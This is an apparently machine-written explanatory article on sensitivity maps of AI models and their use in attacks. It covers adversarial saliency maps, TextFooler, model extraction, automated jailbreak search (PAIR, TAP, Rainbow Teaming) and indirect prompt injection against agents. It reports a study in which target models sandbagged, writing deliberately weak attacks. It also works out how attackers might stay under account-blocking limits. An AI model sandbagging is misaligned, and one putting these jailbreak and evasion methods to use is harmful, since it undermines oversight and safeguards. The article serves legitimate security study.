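# Behavioral Sensitivity Maps of AI Models and Their Use by Attackers

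## Behavioral sensitivity maps and the cost of finding a failure

A behavioral sensitivity map is a systematic record of how, and how much, an AI model's behavior changes when chosen features of its input change. Most of the models at issue are large language models, programs that read a text (the prompt) and write a continuation. The continuation depends on the question, as it should, but also on things that ought to matter less, such as word order, punctuation, the profession a user claims to have, or an example placed before the question.

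Developers make such maps to find and repair failures. In safety work the typical failure is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. Attackers look for jailbreaks too, and a map made for repair could save them a good deal of searching. How much it saves depends on how they search and what they lose with each failed attempt.

### The map as a function

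A behavioral sensitivity map uses a list of n features, each of which a prompt either has or lacks. For each set S of features present in a prompt, the map gives a number v(S) that measures the model's behavior, such as the share of answers that are correct or the share of requests that the model refuses. The mapmakers choose the features and the judge, human or automatic, that turns answers into numbers. When the map measures how often the model gives in to an attack, v(S) is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

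A sensitivity map can show variation that comes from poor scoring rather than from the model. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions under twelve wordings of the instructions. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small model, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under a conventional scoring rule, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the right thing, the standard deviation fell to 0.005, so most of the apparent sensitivity had come from the scoring. But individual answers can change even when average accuracy is steady, and an attacker needs only one to change. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA, a hard science test, and their verdict was the same under all twelve wordings for only 52% of the questions.

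The direction of a change in behavior matters as well as its size. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, asked three small models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With a prompt that stressed contradiction, Qwen3-4B caught 97% of the real contradictions, up from 81%. Its overall accuracy barely moved (85.8% to 86.4%), so a map of accuracy alone would have shown almost no change.

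### Three ways to make a map

The method that needs the fewest queries changes one feature at a time. The mapmaker queries the model with the full prompt, then again with each feature removed in turn, and notes the differences. This takes n + 1 queries for n features. The scores can be misleading when features work together. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives the smallest possible example, with two features, a and b. Suppose that a is a worked example, b is an instruction to go step by step, and a model solves some puzzle only when the prompt contains both. Then v is 1 with both features and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature from the full prompt lowers v from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although v is only 1 for the full prompt.

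The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, repairs the accounting. It treats features as players who join a group one after another, and credits each with the average of what it adds on joining, over every possible order:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, a and b, there are two orders. In each, the first feature to join adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each feature gets ½. The values add up to the full effect, as they always do when v(S) is a fixed number.

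If the example is changed so that either feature alone is enough, v equals 1 for a, for b and for the pair. Removing one feature from the full prompt then changes nothing, so the one-at-a-time method scores both at 0 and makes them look irrelevant. The Shapley values are ½ and ½, which correctly shows that both features matter, but these are the same values as in the original example, where both features were needed. Blocking feature a solves the problem in the original example but achieves nothing in the altered one, because b is still enough. Shapley values only summarize the map, so a developer who wants to see how features combine needs the full table of v(S).

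Filling in that table takes many queries, since each added feature doubles the number of combinations. Ten features give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so a careful mapmaker queries each combination several times and averages the results. Naudot and colleagues reduce the number of queries by computing Shapley values inside a small window that slides along the prompt, but this loses some of the mathematical guarantees. *Shapley in Context* (2026) suggests grouping features.

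All of this works with black-box access, where a person can only send inputs and read outputs. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) built word-by-word maps this way in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*. They made many slightly altered copies of a prompt, measured how much each one changed the output, and fitted a simple linear model to the results. They wanted a method that didn't need the model's weights because most people can reach the leading models only through a company's programming interface.

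Gradients require white-box access, the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal activity. A model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers h, and everything after that step is smooth arithmetic. Calculus can therefore give the effect of a tiny change Δh on the log probability of some next word y:

log p(y | h + Δh) − log p(y | h) ≈ ∇ log p(y | h) · Δh

The length of the gradient ∇ log p serves as a sensitivity score. One forward and backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every part of the input, whereas the full Shapley calculation would need 2ⁿ queries. However, the approximation holds only for small changes, and swapping a word is a large one. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, applied the method to eleven open models of up to four billion parameters. They found that typing errors changed the models' internal state more than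 paraphrases did, and that in most of the models the template around a question explained more of the variation in output scores than the question itself.

A company has white-box access to its own models, and anyone can get the same access to an open-weight model by downloading its weights. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior, either from its inputs and outputs or from its internal computation.

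### What maps of harmless tasks look like

*On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open-weight models on a very simple question, whether a listed set of three or four items contains a given item. The researchers varied the wording, quotation marks, brackets and item order, and ran every combination on each model. This took more than 60 million queries and the equivalent of about 140 days on a single high-end graphics processor. The models were right between 94.7% and 99.9% of the time, but swapping the order of two card suits made Llama-3.3-70B, a fairly large model, give a wrong answer to a question it had previously answered correctly.

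The researchers then computed Shapley values for the features of the wording. The most important feature was different in every model shown. Some models performed much better when the set came before the item in question, others when it came after. Errors overlapped little from model to model, with one clear exception, a pair of closely related 70-billion-parameter Llama models. These differences are relevant to transfer, the degree to which an attack or a map made on one model holds for another.

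Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, found a similar disagreement on the sum 3 + 2. They put every permitted combination of seven instructions and ten worked sums, five of them wrong, before the question. Across the resulting 8,192 prompts, they measured how each piece changed the probability of the answer 5. An instruction to pretend to be a math expert raised that probability very slightly for Mistral-7B, but lowered it more than any other piece did for GPT-OSS-20B, a larger and newer model.

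Their figures also show that a map can be good on average and far off at the one point somebody cares about. An equation that adds up the effects of the pieces explained roughly three quarters of the variation in each model. But on GPT-OSS-20B it predicts a score of 3.3 for the bare question, which scores 1 by definition because every score is a ratio to the bare question.

The starkest result comes from a very small and old model. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences in which one person hands an object to another, and asked it to supply the recipient's name. The object was one of eight that earlier researchers had treated as interchangeable. When it was "the keys", GPT-2 failed on 42 of 45 sentences (93.3%). It failed on 19 of the 255 sentences with the other seven objects (7.5%). Changing one phrase changed accuracy by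 about 86 percentage points. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% in five separate samples of sentences.

The explanation for the failures was much less reliable. Using a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, the two researchers found one, labeled "cryptographic keys", that was on average 56 times more active in the failures. This suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of a word, but deleting the feature lowered accuracy on those sentences from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of raising it, and a different feature ranked first in four of the five samples. A developer needs the explanation to repair the cause, while someone who only wants to make GPT-2 fail can do without it. The audit took about twenty minutes on a laptop.

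It is unclear how far such findings apply to strong models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, both since superseded, on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three very different prompts. Accuracy varied by no more than two percentage points between prompts. But both models got about 98% right, which leaves little room for wording to matter, and the test measures reasoning rather than refusals. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, argues that later models remain sensitive in other ways, such as to how a conversation is divided into turns, the output format a user requests or the tools available. If so, a map of a strong model needs a different list of features, and an old map of a weak one is of limited help to anybody.

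### What a failed attempt costs

People who attack models range from hobbyists who do it for sport to criminals who want help with fraud or malicious software. Hired testers and academic researchers use the same techniques with permission. Many now use automated red teaming, in which programs, often other language models, search for inputs that make a model fail, instead of typing their attempts by hand.

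Most attackers have black-box access to a model that a company runs on its own servers. Each failed attempt takes time and either costs money or counts against a usage limit. It also risks exposing the attacker, because the company can log each prompt, flag suspicious ones and close the account. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer pays for electricity and hardware, but no company monitors the prompts.

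Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of attempts until the first success is 1/p, and the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A map that raises p from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the expected number from 1,000 to 100. If the company blocks an account after 20 attempts, the chance of success before the block rises from about 2% to about 18%. The attacker can then expect to use about 50 accounts without the map and between five and six with it.

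| Chance per attempt (p) | Expected attempts (1/p) | Chance of success within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 88% |

The attacker's success rate per try rises tenfold with each row, but the overall chance of success in the last column rises unevenly. Going from 0.0001 to 0.001 still leaves an attacker with 20 tries almost certain to fail, while going from 0.01 to 0.1 makes an unlikely success likely. A map therefore does the most damage when the model is moderately robust. It may do little harm if the model is very robust, or if it is already so easy to break that attackers hardly need help.

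Making the map also takes queries. At these rates the map saves 900 attempts per success, so an attacker who spent 8,192 queries making it, as many as Lauziere and colleagues used for each model, would save queries overall only from the tenth success. The map saves less if the attack has high universality, meaning that it works across many different harmful requests, because one success then covers many requests and less searching remains. The calculation changes far more if somebody else has already published the map, because the attacker then spends no queries on making it.

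### What the arithmetic assumes

The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that had to pick the 20 most important genes from fixed experimental data. For some models, small changes in wording produced lists with almost no genes in common, although repeating the same wording gave very stable results. Sending a failed prompt twenty more times may therefore amount to little more than one attempt. An attacker has to vary the prompt, which is easier than knowing which variant to try. According to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), language models can write variants of a prompt but cannot tell which will work best. An attacker can use a sensitivity map to rank the variants.

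The formula also treats p as a single known number. Suppose instead that an attacker's chosen line of attack is equally likely to be worthless (p = 0) or fairly good (p = 0.02). The average is still 0.01, but the chance of success within 20 attempts drops from 18% to under 17%, and the expected number of attempts becomes infinite because half the time the attack never succeeds. Real attackers would learn from their failures and switch approaches, which raises p, while the company may be patching the model, which lowers it.

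Finally, the calculation assumes that the company counts attempts without reading them. If a map is public, the company can watch for the inputs it recommends, and good monitoring can cancel the map's whole advantage. An attacker with p = 0.01 who gets only two attempts before a block has about a 2% chance of success, the same as an attacker without a map who gets twenty.

### Three ways a map can help an attacker

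Raising p is the most obvious way to find failures in fewer attempts. In a real but harmless case with GPT-2, a person who picks sentences at random from the 300 needs 4.9 attempts on average to find a failure, while a person who knows about the keys needs 1.07.

A map can also shrink the region that an attacker has to search. If exactly one of 1,000 candidate inputs works, trying them in random order without repeats takes 500.5 attempts on average. If a map correctly rules out 900 of the candidates, the average falls to 50.5. A reliable record of where a model does not fail can therefore help an attacker, even though it looks harmless and contains no successful inputs.

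An attacker may also search for failures on an open-weight model, where the search takes only computing time, and try only the successful attacks on the real target. If one in five transfers, the attacker expects to need five attempts on the target, however many thousands failed on the open-weight model, and has a 99% chance of succeeding before being blocked at 20 attempts. These figures depend on the transfer rate, which the findings on set membership and on 3 + 2 suggest can be very low between unrelated models and higher between closely related ones. Both studies concern simple errors, though, and jailbreaks may transfer differently.

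### The same map in a developer's hands

The same calculation applies to a developer with a limited budget for testing. One hundred sentences drawn at random from the GPT-2 set would produce about 20 failures, while one hundred about keys would produce about 93. Kim and colleagues recommend their measurements for auditing prompts, but warn that someone could use the same knowledge to steer models toward biased judgments or misleading explanations.

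An attacker needs only one working input, while a developer wants to know about every kind of failure. Quality-diversity search is therefore useful to developers, because it keeps the best example found in each cell of a grid of input types instead of one best example overall. The 2026 "Manifold of Failure" maps are grids of this kind. Developers can also test without risk of being blocked, look inside the model and, most importantly, change it.

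Repairing a flaw makes an old map less useful to attackers. If GPT-2's makers brought its failure rate on the keys down to the 7.5% of the other objects, anyone still following the old map would need about 13 attempts per failure instead of 1.07. This is the rationale for coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected developer about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. It works best for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. A fix doesn't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the old map remains accurate for them.

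## Early attacks on classifiers that used explanation maps

Researchers used sensitivity maps to attack classifiers years before today's chatbots appeared. A classifier sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or positive and negative reviews. It often returns a probability for each class, so an attacker can see even a small step toward a wrong answer, whereas an attacker who gets the same refusal twice from a chatbot can't tell from the wording whether the second attempt came closer.

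### Derivatives of an image classifier

Saliency maps began as pictures that explain an image classifier by showing which pixels affect its answer. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted them to attack classifiers. They started from the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives with one entry for each combination of input feature and output class. The entry ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score of class j changes as feature i increases. For a classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes, the matrix has 7,840 entries.

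Their toy example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and a single output. They trained a tiny network on the logical AND, so that after rounding, the output should be 1 only when both inputs are 1. With one output, the matrix shrinks to a pair of numbers:

∇F = [ ∂F/∂x₁ , ∂F/∂x₂ ]

At the input (1, 0.37), the network's output is 0.11, which correctly rounds to 0. At (1, 0.43), the output is 0.95, which rounds to 1, although x₂ still rounds to 0 and the correct answer is still 0. Raising x₂ by 0.06 raised the output by 0.84. The output's derivative with respect to x₂ spikes near these two points and is close to zero wherever either input is near 0. An attacker who has computed this derivative knows to search around (1, 0.4) and can skip the area around (1, 0).

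With ten classes, an attacker usually wants one particular wrong answer, the target class t. The "adversarial saliency map" gives each pixel a score for how well it serves that aim:

S(i) = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ × | Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ |

The score is 0 unless brightening pixel i raises the classifier's output for the target class without raising its total output for the other classes. The attack changes the highest-scoring pixels, recomputes the map and repeats until the classifier gives the target class or the image has changed too much.

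Very few single pixels passed both tests, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs instead. In their illustration, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the others, so it narrowly fails. A second has derivatives of −0.5 and −6 and also fails. Their sums are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair easily passes even though neither pixel passes alone.

They tested the attack on LeNet, a well-known network for reading handwritten digits. For each of 30,000 images, they tried to make the network read it as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them, taking less than a second each. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. In a study with 349 online participants, people read 95.3% of the original digits correctly, and about 90% of the altered ones as long as the changes stayed below 14.29%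 of the pixels.

These results assume white-box access, since the attacker needs the network's weights to compute the derivatives. They show how often the attack works with a map, but not how much longer it would take without one. Defenders could use the same map. Papernot and colleagues found that, before any attack, the share of zero scores on the first map predicted fairly well how hard it would be to pass off a given digit as another.

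### Ranking words by deleting them

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but there is no slight change from one word to another, and many attackers have no derivatives to work with anyway. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, dealt with both problems in an attack program called TextFooler. It deletes each word of a text in turn and records how far the probability of the correct class Y falls:

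I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

The score includes an extra term if deleting the word changes the classifier's answer. This is the one-at-a-time map described earlier, and it also misses words that can each produce the answer alone, such as two words of praise in one review. Black-box access is enough if the classifier returns its confidence as well as its answer.

TextFooler then works down the list, starting with the most important word. For each word, it tries synonyms that fit the grammar and preserve the meaning, and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in its original answer. It stops once the classifier's answer changes.

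BERT, then a leading language model, was the strongest of the targets. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6% after TextFooler replaced 13.9% of the words, using an average of 827 queries per review. On a set of real and fake news articles averaging 885 words, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%, but the attack needed an average of 4,403 queries per article. Making the map took one query per word, or roughly 12% to 20% of the queries on the five classification datasets. Nearly all the rest were used to try synonyms.

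*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the ranking was worth even that much. Earlier comparisons had often changed the permitted synonyms along with the search method, so nobody could tell which change had helped. Yoo and colleagues held the synonyms and rules fixed and varied only the search method.

The simplest search without a map is greedy search, which tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best change and repeats. For a text of 150 words with ten substitutes each, making ten changes this way takes nearly 15,000 queries. A search that ranks the words first uses about 150 queries on the ranking and then ten on each word it reaches, or about 250 for ten words. Beam search is a more thorough version of greedy search that keeps several partly altered texts at each step. Particle swarm optimization keeps a population of 60 texts and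 recombines the best ones.

The table gives results for BERT on Yelp reviews with two sources of substitutes, the dictionaries HowNet and WordNet. The query counts are averages per successfully attacked review.

| Search | Success (HowNet) | Queries (HowNet) | Success (WordNet) | Queries (WordNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 72.3% | 279 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 54.3% | 238 |
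| Greedy | 93.2% | 3,668 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, eight texts | 95.6% | 19,810 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

With HowNet, the ranked search uses about a tenth as many queries as the greedy search, and its success rate is 1.3 percentage points lower. With WordNet, it uses about a sixth as many, and its success rate is 8.9 points lower. Compared with the particle swarm, it uses less than a hundredth as many queries, and its success rate is 4.7 points lower in one case and 20.6 points lower in the other.

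Most of this saving comes from not reconsidering every word after every change, rather than from the map. The search in the first row of the table also goes through the text one word at a time, but in random order, and it uses even fewer queries. Ranking the words raises the success rate, by nearly 20 points with HowNet but only 0.4 points with WordNet. Yoo and colleagues tested fifteen combinations of model, dataset and synonym source. Ranking by deletion had a higher success rate than random order in fourteen of them, but the median gain was only 1.7 points, and the ranked search used more queries in all fifteen. It tended to change fewer words, at least on the Yelp reviews, where it changed 5.1% of the words with HowNet, compared with 7.5% for the random search.

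On short texts, the ranking can waste queries. When BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the ranked search with one set of synonyms used 22 queries and succeeded 18.5% of the time, while the greedy search used seven and succeeded 19.8% of the time. The ranking is also a disadvantage under very low query limits, because it uses up queries before the attacker can try a single substitute. An attacker whose account will be blocked after 20 queries cannot finish ranking the words in a typical Yelp review.

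Yoo and colleagues also ranked words by their gradients, which requires white-box access. In 12 of the 15 combinations, the black-box rankings did as well or better. Using gradients mainly saved the queries needed for ranking.

Fast attacks are also useful to developers, who can train a classifier on large numbers of altered texts to make it more robust. But the word ranking for one review is little help in predicting the ranking for the next, so an attacker makes a new one for every text, and publishing old rankings would save little work for anyone.

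### From explanations to a copy of the model

Explanations of single inputs reveal more about a model when someone collects many of them. In 2018, banks, hospitals and courts were facing demands to explain automated decisions, and saliency maps were a popular way to do so. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) asked what would happen if a company kept its model secret but returned the gradient with each answer.

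For a linear model the secret is gone after one query. Such a model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

In a linear model, the derivative with respect to each input xᵢ is its weight wᵢ, whatever the input values, so the gradient is the list of weights. An ordinary query returns only the weighted sum, which is one equation in d unknowns, so the attacker needs d queries. For f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 5x₃, ordinary queries at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) return 2, −3 and 5, one at a time, while a gradient query at any point returns all three. For a one-layer classifier of 28-by-28-pixel images, the attacker needs one gradient query instead of 784 ordinary ones.

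A network with two layers is only linear in patches. It has h hidden units, each of which is either on or off for a given input:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

The gradient changes only when a unit switches, and it then jumps by that unit's contribution, wᵢAᵢ, up to sign. The algorithm of Milli and colleagues moves along a random line through the input space and locates each jump by binary search. After h jumps it has recovered every unit, and solving a system of linear equations determines the signs.

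They proved that, if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, this recovers an equivalent network with high probability. The number of queries is proportional to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs d. With ordinary queries, the number required is at least proportional to d × h. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights, and an ordinary query returns one number about them, while a gradient query returns 784. Any method therefore needs at least roughly 100 gradients, and theirs exceeds that minimum only by a logarithmic factor.

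The same result shows that the added danger is limited, because the attack is also possible without explanations. An attacker can estimate a gradient by slightly changing each of the d inputs in turn and observing the output. The algorithm then needs about d times as many ordinary queries.

Milli and colleagues trained copies of a model to match its answers, with or without its gradients. For a small convolutional network that reads digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries or 1,000 ordinary ones. On CIFAR10, a harder set of color photographs, the same type of network took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 ordinary ones. Gradients averaged over noisy versions of the input, a common way to make saliency maps easier to read, revealed almost as much about the original as the raw gradients did.

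The advantage shrank for two larger image networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, where gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. When the attacker used a ResNet to copy VGG11, gradients helped very little. All of these models are much smaller than a modern language model, so the results are weak evidence that anyone could copy such a model from its explanations. Milli and colleagues measured how accurate the copies were but did not use them to attack the originals. Still, a good enough copy would give an attacker something close to white-box access. The attacker could then run an attack like that of Papernot and colleagues on the copy, without sending the real system any failed attempts.

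### The doubt about real attackers

By 2022 there were thousands of papers on attacking machine learning models, but people who defended such models for a living were mostly unimpressed. At a seminar in Germany that July, attendees from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, who included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, argued this point in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), using cases from industry.

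Facebook's defense against spam shows why a map may be hard to make in practice. It has four layers. The first three check for automation, for fake or stolen accounts and for suspicious activity, and the last is a classifier that examines the content of a post. The first layer blocks the rapid repeated queries that a black-box map requires. TextFooler needs an exact probability each time it deletes a word, but a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible and may get different responses to the same post.

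The group then looked for real gradient attacks. They searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures for two relevant terms, which returned two and six hits. They also obtained 9,174 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022, and went through about half of them to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions. Of these, 25 restyled the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 cropped the image, and a few left out both name and logo. These tricks were simple, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

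This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that no attackers use sophisticated ones. The pages came from those the detector was uncertain about, so they would not include an attack good enough to make it confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot tell a computed evasion from a lucky guess without asking the attacker. In a talk the next year, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

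Their third case concerns the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, four teams got all ten phishing pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with 320 queries had two experts and made its final submission on day 42, partly because it was waiting to see how others did, while the entrant with 608 worked alone and finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 probably automated most of its work. A calculation that counts only attempts, like the one in the previous section, leaves out the attacker's time and skill.

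Even so, the argument is stronger against gradients than against maps. A phisher who blurs a logo does so because they believe the detector depends on it, and that belief is a rough sensitivity map learned from experience. If expertise is the hardest part of an attack to acquire, a published map could help an ordinary attacker more than the query counts suggest, because it provides some of that expertise.

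Later work has mostly narrowed the dispute. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examines image classifiers that companies offer over the internet. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but attacks on the commercial services were less effective, and the paper attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that detect network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. It adds that outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients or easily query it.

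*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection differently, by modeling an attacker who has no gradients but runs much the same search, picking changes at random and keeping the best. On this view, a gradient saves the attacker computation but isn't necessary. The black-box word rankings and Milli and colleagues' estimated gradients also support this view.

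Attackers can also access models more easily now. Apruzzese and colleagues warned that making a system's code public was increasingly dangerous because it exposes the system to attack at several levels. Anyone can now download an open-weight language model and compute its gradients in private, and researchers have used such gradients to optimize suffixes that jailbreak language models.

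## Automated red teaming without a published map

A published map helps an attacker only as much as it improves on the attacker's own search. If a program can already find a working jailbreak for $50, a map that halves the cost saves $25, which is unlikely to decide whether anyone commits a crime. If the search would cost $50,000, or would fail, the map could matter a great deal.

TextFooler and similar attacks relied on probabilities, which a chatbot normally doesn't return with its answers. Automated red teaming instead uses a judge, usually another language model, to score how far the target complied in each answer. The scores guide the next attempts, and any that the program saves form a private, incomplete sensitivity map of the target.

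### How search programs use failed attempts

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another, a chatbot, and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. The simplest version generated a large number of questions without feedback and kept those that drew offensive replies. Other versions used the successful questions as examples for the next batch, or trained the question-writing model on them. The resulting map lists failures but doesn't show which features of the questions caused them.

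PAIR, a method from 2023, uses the replies as well. An attacking model reads the target's answer and the judge's score, then rewrites its prompt and tries again. On the chatbots of the time, it often needed fewer than twenty queries. Its map is the history of one attack, which records which changes of wording raised the score and which didn't. TAP, from the same year, uses a tree search: at each step it makes several rewrites, discards any that have drifted off the subject, sends the rest and continues from those that score best. Because the rewrites start from the same prompt, their scores show roughly how much each change helped, much as deleting one feature at a time shows how much each feature matters.

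Rainbow Teaming (2024) applied quality-diversity search to language models. The search fills a grid with prompts, with kinds of harm along one axis and styles of attack along the other. The program takes a prompt from one cell, rewrites it to suit another, and has a judge compare the result with the prompt already in that cell. The more effective prompt stays in the cell. The finished grid shows how the model responds to different combinations of harm and attack style. The 2026 "Manifold of Failure" maps use a similar grid to compare search methods.

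With reinforcement learning, the map builds up in the attacking model's weights. The program rewards the model for each success and adjusts its weights so that similar prompts become more likely. Nobody can easily read the knowledge of the target stored there, but the trained attacker can use it on a new request. Training takes many attempts, which cost the least on an open-weight model. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, covers attackers trained this way, as well as jailbreaks from small open-weight models that transferred directly to leading systems.

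Investigator agents work more like human testers. They start from a description of some behavior and look for inputs that produce it, often over long conversations. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one model sends messages to the target and operates simulated tools while another scores the transcripts. Such an agent can guess why the behavior occurs, for example that the target complies when a user claims a certain job, and design the next test to check that guess. Of everything in these private maps, such guesses are probably the most similar to what a researcher would publish.

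Except for the grid searches, these programs tend to query near earlier successes, so their maps are detailed in a few places and blank elsewhere.

### One thousand prompts

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treated red teaming as a search on a fixed budget. Their program looks for the set of prompts A that solves this problem:

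maximize Σₚ Σⱼ wⱼ Vⱼ(p), subject to |A| ≤ 1,000, D(A) ≥ 0.7 and C(A) ≥ 0.8

Vⱼ(p) is a score from 0 to 1 for how badly the model fails on prompt p in category j, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. D measures how much the prompts differ from one another, and C is the share of categories with at least one clear failure. Without the conditions on D and C, a program could do well with a thousand variants of the same jailbreak.

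The six categories included leaking private data, gaming a scoring rule and deliberately underperforming. The program started from known attacks, had a language model write new ones for each category, and altered the promising ones over several generations. The target was GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models from the 3 + 2 experiment. Experts then confirmed the failures.

| Search | Confirmed failures |
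|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 |
| Three human experts | 12 |
| Ready-made attack templates | 18 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker | 23 |
| Full program | 47 |
| Full program, without the collected starting prompts | 28 |
| Full program, with random starting prompts | 35 |
| Full program, without the coverage condition | 44 |
| Full program, with 2,000 prompts | 49 |

The starting prompts came from vulnerability databases and academic literature, so removing them gives a rough idea of how much publication helps. The program found 12 fewer failures with random starting prompts and 19 fewer with none. These are sizable drops, but it still found more failures than the human experts, the templates or AdvPrompter.

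Doubling the budget added only two failures. Someone who has sent 1,000 prompts without finding the failure they want would apparently gain little from sending another 1,000 of the same sort. They would need a new idea, which a published map might supply.

Dropping the coverage condition reduced the number of failures found by only three, to 44, but these came from two categories instead of six. That would be a serious defect in an audit, though it might not matter to a criminal with a single aim. The counts also depend on a fairly broad definition of failure. One of the data leaks consisted of realistic personal details that the model may have made up.

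### Asking the target what went wrong

A program like PAIR has to guess from the reply why an attempt failed. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, asked the target why. Their targets were agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents worked in simulated telecom, customer-management, office and coding systems. In direct attacks, the user gave a harmful instruction. In indirect attacks, the instruction was hidden in material the agent would come across during an innocent task.

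After each failure, the next steps were to diagnose the problem and write another attempt. The researchers gave these jobs either to the target's own session, which still contained everything that had just happened, or to a separate session. Within each comparison, the same underlying model did all the jobs.

| Diagnosis by | Next attack by | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
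| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

The target's diagnosis helped partly because the session record included the target's reasoning. When the researchers removed only the reasoning from the record, the attack success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points, for instance from 42% to 25% for direct attacks on Claude Opus 4.7. A developer that hides a model's reasoning from users therefore withholds information that would help an attacker map the model's behavior.

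The drop in the last row appears to have two causes, more refusals and weaker attacks. Refusals rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8% when the target's session had to write the next attack. In one set-up with GPT-5.1, refusals stayed at 3.6%, but the success of direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6% because the model wrote weaker attacks than its own diagnosis warranted. Kang and colleagues call this sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, though they don't claim to know the motive. Sandbagging offers developers little protection here, since a separate session of the same model wrote the next attack quite well.

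An account of the failure from inside the target raised overall success by only 5.9 points, though it is about as good a map as an outsider could hope for. The gain was larger in some cases where the ordinary search did badly, such as indirect attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where success rose from 26.8% to 43.0%. Success for direct attacks on the same model rose only from 42.5% to 43.5%, so knowing why a model refuses isn't always enough to get past the refusal.

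### When a refusal counts as a success

Kang and colleagues could inspect the simulated systems to see whether an attack had caused the intended damage. In most jailbreak studies, researchers have only the model's text, so a person or an automated judge has to decide whether it is harmful. For *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) read 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest borrowed one or left it to the judge.

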